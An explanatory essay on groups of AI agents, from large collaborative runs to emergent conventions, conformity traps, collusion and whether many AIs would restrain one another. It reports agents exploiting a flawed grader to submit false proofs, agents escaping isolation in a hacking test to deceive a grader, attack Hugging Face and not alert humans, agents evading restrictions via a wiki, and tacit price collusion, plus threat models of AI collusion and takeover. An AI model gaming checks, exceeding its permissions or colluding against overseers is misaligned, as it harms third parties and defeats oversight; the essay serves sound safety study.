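Laboratory teams of four or nine agents may be a poor guide to much larger groups, such as the roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force reaches speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, but it is unrelated to the technological singularity. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

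OpenAI's staff launched the agents on 1 September and assigned them every open Millennium Prize problem (famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize) and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth, while others looked for one that breaks down.

Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier relative of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The Navier–Stokes proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

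In those 88 hours, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message they sent, so they evidently did far more work separately than in conversation. OpenAI put the computing cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

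The group solved a problem that one agent could not have solved in the same time. Even if all 10,000 agents worked only for the last 38 hours or so, after the Euler result, one agent at the same pace would have needed more than forty years. But the run doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because too many other things changed.

OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. When a further-trained version became available during the run, the staff switched the agents to it, so the agents that finished the proof were better than the ones that started. The staff also chose which problem to concentrate on, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received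 this help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The Euler run's groups of 100 and 10,000 agents are hard to compare because they worked on different problems and the larger group began with the smaller one's answer. If anything, the Euler result is a reason to give the model much of the credit, since the group of 100 had already made a major discovery with it.

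Repeated attempts could also explain much of the success. If each agent had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof alone, at least one of 10,000 isolated agents would find it 63% of the time. The groups passed ideas to one another, which makes pure luck of this kind unlikely, but OpenAI has reported no run in which the same number of agents worked without communicating. Comparing 10,000 isolated agents with a connected group of the same size, using the same model and hints, would show how much interaction adds beyond the number of attempts.

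Credit is also in dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they released it.

### A search through DNA databases

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a group of Claude agents that searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One find was an enzyme system beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

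One agent seems to have made the discovery, though dividing the search among many presumably made it faster. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, a single agent spotted the repeats by eye. The other agents helped by searching elsewhere, and without them this agent might never have reached the right stretch of DNA. The group may have been needed for the discovery, but it doesn't seem to have detected anything that a single agent couldn't.

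How independently the agents worked is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the system for four years. Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that his team often used Claude and gave it important findings. He suspects that Anthropic's discovery drew on this work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that the new finding matched his team's. Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents owed part of their success to earlier human research, which further weakens the case for a collective discovery.

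### Repeated trying, division of labour or emergence

A group can outperform one agent because it makes more attempts, because its members do different parts of the work, or because their interaction produces something that nobody could have predicted from their individual abilities. On the financial tasks in the agent-scaling study, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time. Independent teams, whose members never communicated, reached about 55%, and centralised teams reached 63%. These figures suggest that about 70% of the gain came from making more attempts in parallel, and the rest from an orchestrator dividing the work and checking it. The orchestrator's contributions are ordinary benefits of management, which someone who knew the agents and the task would expect.

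Communication mattered more on the web-search tasks. Teams whose agents worked independently did 35% worse than a single agent, while teams that debated did 9% better. Interaction can therefore be valuable, but much of its benefit on these tasks came from making up for the loss caused by splitting up the work.

Groups of agents seem most useful when a job has largely independent parts, when there is too much material for one agent to handle well, or when a search covers many possibilities and each result is quick to check. They also help when agents have access to different documents. They do badly when each step depends on the last or when explaining the job takes longer than doing it. They usually also do badly when one agent already does the job well.

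The capability claim is thus true for some tasks, mostly in the sense Bedau calls resultant. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best candidate for more than that, because its agents built on one another's partial results at a scale nobody had tried before on such a problem. Tracing the decisive idea through the 2.7 million messages might show whether it came from one agent, from a long exchange among many, or from the summaries the staff passed around. Until someone does this, division of labour and a very large number of attempts by a very good model are enough to explain the result.

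## Do groups of agents behave in ways their members would not?

A group can behave in new ways without getting better at solving problems. Suppose one of the hospital's agents approves payments to suppliers. When its developers test it alone, it rejects an invoice that no contract supports. Once deployed, it sees that nineteen other agents have marked a similar invoice as valid, and it approves the payment. The agent is the same in both cases, but the test didn't include the other agents' messages.

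The developers could have found this problem without running twenty agents, by showing one agent nineteen invented approvals and watching what it did. In a "staged test" like this, one real agent responds to messages that the testers have written. Staged tests matter for the safety claim that nobody can infer a group's behaviour from its members. If a staged test would have revealed the group's behaviour in advance, that behaviour could have been inferred from its members, and the testers had only left something out of their tests.

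### How agents settle on a convention

In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a name from a list. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of one language model, using ten letters as the names. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its prompt didn't mention a wider population, and it wasn't rewarded for agreement across the group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also settled on a single letter.

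Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance, but populations of them favoured M.

The bias appears by an agent's third encounter. Agents almost always keep a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch, but after two mismatches they treat the letters differently. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, agents pick Q only 45% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would pick it 85% of the time. This makes M slightly more common, so agents meet it and match on it more often, until everyone uses it.

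A single agent with the right history already has the group's bias, and a tester can write that history into its prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents, which is true when those agents have empty memories.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) systematically studied how interaction changes agents' biases. They gave a model every possible memory, recorded how likely it was to choose each of two words, and used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched games between real agents. The researchers found that interaction can strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it. For example, single agents running on four different models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations running on two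 of the models settled on "her", while those running on the other two settled on "his".

Group size also changed the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay", so a developer who tested groups of four would have missed the reversal. In small groups, early chance often determines which word wins, but its effect averages out in large groups, where the slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome every time. The group size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

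For very large populations, Flint and colleagues could replace the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that lose memory k through a new encounter, and the sum counts those that gain it. All the probabilities come from tests of one model, and the equation gives the winning word without tracking individual agents. Because the equation provides this shortcut, the outcome in a large population is arguably not even weakly emergent by Bedau's test.

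The shortcut works only when the game is very small. An agent that remembers five encounters has 1,365 possible memories if the game has two words, and more than 10 billion if it has ten. Agents doing real work remember whole documents, which allow far more possibilities.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention, by adding agents that always played one letter to populations that had already agreed on the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, so the human figure would be a poor guide to how easily an attacker could change a group of agents' behaviour.

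### Why group size matters for agreement

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked whether agents would agree when they had no reason to. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's choices and chooses again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

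P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd.

Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent joins the majority 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, it joins only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks back towards an even split. The boundary is at β = 1, where a small majority only just sustains itself.

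Complete agreement takes more than this, because an agent facing a unanimous crowd still sometimes picks the other option, with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 1.8% when β is 2. At that rate, a group of 20 would have 0.36 dissenters on average and would often be unanimous, while a group of 1,000 would have about 18 and would almost never be unanimous. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

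A second problem for large groups is that, with most models, β itself falls as the list of other agents gets longer. Simple counting did not decline in the same way, so miscounting doesn't seem to be the cause. Together, the two effects limit agreement to groups of about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

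These models are old, and the pattern suggests that newer ones can agree in larger groups. But agreeing on a meaningless option is much simpler than working together. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study showed only that "a basic ingredient is in place". A staged test predicts the result of this experiment almost perfectly, because each agent only reads a list of other agents' choices.

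### Groups stuck on a view their members disfavour

De Marzo and a partly different team then replaced the arbitrary options with positions on which a model may have a leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as mandatory and voluntary voting. The formula gains one term:

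P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where h measures the agent's own leaning towards the first option.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent picks the first option 69% of the time. When all the others support the second option, it picks the first only 4% of the time. A group that starts evenly split will therefore move towards the first option. But a group that starts almost unanimous for the second will stay that way for a very long time, with about 94% of its agents supporting an option that each would usually reject if the others were evenly split.

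A slightly stronger leaning removes the trap. If h is 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks the first option 77% of the time instead of 69%, and the group finds its way back from any starting point. For any β above 1, a group can get stuck only if h is smaller in size than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this comes to 0.27.

When the team started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, this line correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. By the same measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents, and about 30% could trap a group of GPT-5 mini agents. Stubborn agents from outside can also push a group into the trap. In one experiment, 35 of them joined 50 ordinary agents and later left, and the ordinary agents kept the position the stubborn ones had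 imposed. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones would have been enough.

De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", a rather strong term for a group opposing the model's own leaning. That leaning may have nothing to do with what people want; one of the pairs, for example, was cats and dogs. The agents also answered with a single phrase and had no memory or way to check facts, so the results may not carry over to agents that investigate before they decide.

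The paper concludes that aligning individual agents does not guarantee that the group will be aligned. This is right if developers test agents only in isolation. But β and h come from one agent's answers when it is shown lists of other agents' opinions, so a developer could stage such tests to measure them and predict which groups would get stuck.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, proposes a rule for when such predictions work. Itkin replaced the agents in eight published simulations, including the agreement game, with simple formulas fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand queries. The formulas' accuracy depended mainly on what each agent sees. If all the agents react to the same figure, such as an inflation rate, the error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times smaller for 10,000 agents than for 100. If each agent reacts mainly to its own neighbours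 or community, the error stops shrinking or even grows, because the formula leaves out the pattern of connections.

In most working groups, different agents read different messages, so staged tests should predict their behaviour less well. The tests can still show how an agent responds to a particular message, but not which messages it will receive.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind published an experiment on a working group of this kind in September 2026. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planned to study cheating. They gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own persona, and asked for proofs in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and consult a shared library, to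 which the system added every proof that an automatic grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt, but only the grader enforced the rule.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a hard conjecture. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents submitted false proofs of the other 34.

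According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the researchers classified 9% of the agents as "exploiters" that used the flaw and 5% as "converts" that held back at first but later used it. Another 24% refused to cheat and raised the alarm. The remaining 62% never found out about the flaw because it all happened so quickly. Almost half of the group's results were false even though 86% of its members hadn't cheated.

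The protest failed because the protesters had no power to stop the cheating. Some sent bug reports through a private feedback channel that nobody was monitoring. One refused to prove more theorems until someone restored the contest's integrity, which left more problems for the cheats. Another wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" But no agent could overrule the grader, and the library kept presenting the false proofs as examples. Each accepted proof also removed its problem from the pool, so an honest agent could lose all its work on a problem to a cheat that had made almost no effort.

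Testing agents one at a time would probably have missed the danger. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of finding the flaw and using it. The chance of seeing this at least once in twenty trials is only 18%. Among 100 agents, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 63%, and with a shared library, all of them can use that agent's discovery. This part of the result doesn't require any agent to behave in a new way, because the group gave a rare event more chances to happen and then spread it.

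The converts are a better example of agents behaving differently because of the group. They turned to cheating after seeing false proofs pass the grader and cheating agents take the problems they were working on. A staged test could have reproduced this by giving an agent a library of false proofs and a shrinking list of problems. But the developers would have had to repeat it many times, because agents running on the same model ended up on both sides. The shares also come from a single run and might have been quite different if the agent that found the flaw had reported it.

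### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group formed by accident during a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. About 1,200 agents bypassed the isolation and began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

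OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

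ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and came across traces of one another. Within hours, the group could work out the secret strings without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had got their answers, so they spent the following days trying to deceive that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI wasn't running one, and the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the strings on the first night.

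The group soon developed a hierarchy. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

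Dozens or hundreds of agents at a time worked on shared projects, mostly aimed at misleading the grader. They also invented ways to organise themselves. One agent created a mailbox for replies, but no others used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. Mailboxes then spread much as letters did in the naming game, although a mailbox, unlike a letter, was useful in itself. Agents could also tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. After confusion over who had written what, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures. These rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

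Most surprisingly, some agents risked their own tasks for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could ruin their chances. Several agreed and crashed or ended their own runs. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but it concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

Many of the volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they expected the grader to disqualify them anyway for having seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, after judging the risk to its score too high. Still, many agents shared discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work.

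### Why so many agents joined

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the grader. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for the site, and by the next morning it had a way to read private data. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%.

An AI classifier labelled the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

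Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another, which had asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that sent an alert. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. DeepMind's protesters had a feedback channel, but they also ran on a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that a channel would have led these agents to report the attack.

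Developers could have predicted part of this by testing single agents. The agents were trying to cheat before they met, so a developer who gave one agent an impossible task and read its reasoning could have seen the tendency. A staged test with an invented message board would probably have shown that agents join in. If 90% of agents do so, the chance that five in a row refuse is 1 in 100,000. But the agents on the board were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. Most of them had impossible tasks and had looked for a way round them. Testers who used ordinary, solvable tasks might have seen nothing wrong.

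It would have been much harder to predict how far the group would get. Nobody could have learned from one agent that a coordinator would appear, that recruiters would find volunteers, or that a search for information about a grader would turn into an attack on another company. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. This is the clearest case so far of behaviour that developers could have discovered only by running a group. The individual tendencies behind it were ordinary, however. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

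### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for anyone to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents helping them had lied.

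Wijk and colleagues also had incomplete records, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

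The broad outline is fairly secure, because thousands of messages and many transcripts support it. The agents' motives are less certain, because an agent's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour, and because another AI system selected most of the examples here.

The behaviour of earlier groups would have warned OpenAI better than any test of a single agent. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Clark describes another case from mid-June, when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were meant to look things up on the web and were not supposed to be able to write anything there. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways round their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. The wiki agents did much less harm than those in July, but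 they had already shown that agents would find one another and cooperate to cheat.

### Moltbook

People can also easily mistake mostly human activity for a society of agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, invent a secret language and publish manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

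Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. The result is close to zero for an agent that posts almost exactly every four hours, and well above 1 for one that posts five times in an hour and then not for two days. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked as if people were prompting them, and the rest were unclear.

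None of the six phenomena that made the news began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts announcing the religion and the first claims of consciousness came from agents that posted at irregular intervals. Agents wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions suggested it to all of them. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that anyone could post as any agent.

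Li's statistics are weaker than they sound. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators, and clearly autonomous agents are so rare that four agents picked at random would include none about half the time. An agent can also post irregularly without human help, for example if it posts only when something on the site matches its interests. Li tries to confirm the method with a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but reports in one place that agents prompted by people came back first and in another that autonomous agents did.

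Some agents probably did write their own posts. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents three agents whose technical traces, in Lewis's view, rule out human control. They described their own memory files and limits and managed them with ideas adapted from human culture, such as the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings. But this is evidence about what individual agents can write, and a developer could look for such writing in a single agent with the same files.

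The agents on Moltbook interacted very little. Almost 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. Tests of single agents with the same instructions would therefore have predicted much of what the Moltbook agents wrote.

The main lesson for researchers is to find out what instructions each agent received before attributing any behavior to the group. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read the agents' original tasks, which limited them to using the specified weakness in their own target. Moltbook's public posts don't include the instructions owners gave their agents, so even a better statistical method could only estimate how much of the dramatic behavior came from people.

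## Would many agents restrain one another or act together?

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, so the attack is weak evidence about what agents from rival companies would do. If thousands of organisations run their own advanced AI systems, the others might restrain a dangerous one, or they might join it. A plural singularity would be safer than a single superintelligence only if the systems restrained one another and also protected people, because systems that keep one another in check can still all harm people.

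### Drexler's case for restraint

Drexler argued in 2019 and again in 2022 that people can arrange advanced AI systems so that the systems don't collude. In a later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

Collusion works best when the participants are few and similar, can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can carry on if one drops out. Drexler recommends the opposite: many systems with different training and opposed aims, narrow channels of communication, no memory between tasks, and little knowledge of the wider situation. The work should also be set up so that one honest system can expose the rest. For a large project, some AI systems would compete to propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and separate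 systems would monitor the work.

Suppose a plot can succeed only if 20 AI systems all keep silent, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 keep silent is only 36% if they decide independently, but 95% if they are copies that always decide alike.

Rewards can widen this gap. Suppose each member gets 100 if a plot succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a system that reports the plot gets 40. A system that relies on 19 independent partners can expect only about 38 from staying silent, so it does better to report them. Competition authorities use the same principle when they spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how measures from human institutions could carry over to AI agents. The reward works only if the systems want it and believe that people will deliver it.

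Having many agents does not by itself prevent a plot. Suppose 2% of agents would join one and any ten are enough to carry it out. A group of 100 agents will almost never include ten willing members, but a group of 1,000 will more than 99% of the time. The Hugging Face attack was this kind of plot, since it could go ahead without the agent that refused. Drexler's condition that one defector can ruin the plot therefore matters more than the number of agents.

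Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, which is easier to defend than a claim about all of them. But developers have reasons not to meet his conditions, since copies of one model are convenient, and agents with long memories and open communication often work better. The conditions will hold only where someone wants to prevent collusion and can impose them on the agents. Even then, the conditions may fail, as OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents did in July.

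### How many powers could become one

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dominant AI, a world government or a set of rules that nobody can break. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that a world with many powers might later become a singleton. One power could pull ahead through a later technological advance. A group of copies with the same goals could also outgrow its rivals, because it would need little effort to guard against disloyal members. Or the powers could agree to merge to avoid the losses of arms races and war.

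A merger by treaty needs some way to check that everyone complies, which human states have often lacked. Advanced AI might provide one, for instance if the parties jointly built a system to enforce the terms. But they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and a party that expected to grow stronger might prefer to wait.

Yudkowsky thinks that very capable agents would cooperate without a formal treaty. If twenty superintelligences can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to think that people could get them to betray one another anyway. Each could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't take part in this bargain because they couldn't predict the superintelligences well enough.

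Agents that each want to control everything can still have something to bargain over, because fighting would leave less to divide. This answers the common objection that one agent's gain must be the other's loss. Suppose two AI systems are competing for resources worth 100, a war would destroy 40, and each has an even chance of winning what remains. Each can expect 30 from a war but 50 from an equal split.

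However, one of the two might do even better by siding with people against the other, especially if people control the chips and power stations it needs. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his premise that AI systems can predict one another much better than people can predict them. This is plausible for copies of one model, because each can use its own likely behavior as a guide to the others', but less plausible for systems from rival companies that keep their models secret. Greater intelligence would help these systems bluff as well as detect bluffs.

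Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they would prevent disaster when stronger ones arrive six months later. Drexler answers that people could use the weaker systems to design defences, test them against simulated attacks and build them before the stronger systems arrive. They disagree partly about how much time people would have to do this, which an intelligence explosion would reduce.

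Copies of one model can fail to restrain one another even without agreeing to act together, because when one copy misses the danger in a plan, the others may miss it too. But copies of a model don't necessarily share aims. Two copies that work for rival firms have different instructions, and in pricing experiments such copies sometimes cooperate and sometimes don't.

### High prices without an agreement

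Markets are convenient for testing whether agents cooperate against outsiders, because economists can calculate both the competitive price and the price a perfect cartel would charge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being an AI.

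The competitive price was 1.47 and the cartel price was 1.92. Agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume settled at an average of 1.69, about halfway between those prices. Agents whose instructions stressed profit instead charged more, sometimes more than the cartel price. Charging above the cartel price reduces both sellers' profits, so these agents can't all have been calculating the best price for a cartel.

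The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds. Sellers can punish one another this way without talking.

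Newer models still behave this way. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. Sellers can also cooperate by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products did this without being instructed to.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing Drexler's conditions. They varied the number of sellers and their aims, information and size. They mostly used models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

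| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One large model, one smaller | +21% | – |
| Three alike | +36% | – |
| Four alike | +11% | – |
| Five alike | +3% | – |

Different aims and unequal information weakened cooperation, as Drexler would expect, and five sellers couldn't sustain it. But adding a third seller raised prices, and a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Differences in patience or information removed more than half of the price rise with DeepSeek, but only about a quarter to two-fifths with GPT-5-mini. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result justifies repeating the test with stronger models.

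A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents to 29% below the competitive level. Developers can therefore influence whether agents collude quite easily, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

Limiting what agents can see also helps. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their plans at most once every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. With full records, 96% to 99% of the agents' notes discussed how to deal with the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they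 had summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices.

One of Bichler and colleagues' agents even drew a very simple program into high prices. The program raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent began matching the program's price in round 3, so both kept making sales, and by round 21 they had reached the highest price allowed. A better learning program instead stayed just below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit, until the agent gave up and prices fell. Whether a system restrains an agent evidently depends on what the system does, as well as on whether it differs from the agent.

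These experiments show that agents can cooperate against outsiders without any message or instruction to do so. But the agents were following instructions to earn money for their owners, and it was customers who lost out, so the experiments are weaker evidence that agents would unite against the people they serve.

### Agents that can make deals

Communication makes cooperation easier. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that sellers in one simulated market colluded much more when they could send messages. Pressure from an authority figure also increased collusion, while oversight reduced it. In the underlying study, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), this oversight meant that another agent read every message between sellers and scored it for signs of collusion, and the sellers' instructions warned that colluders would lose their licences.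 One AI system helped restrain others in this case, but it was backed by a credible penalty.

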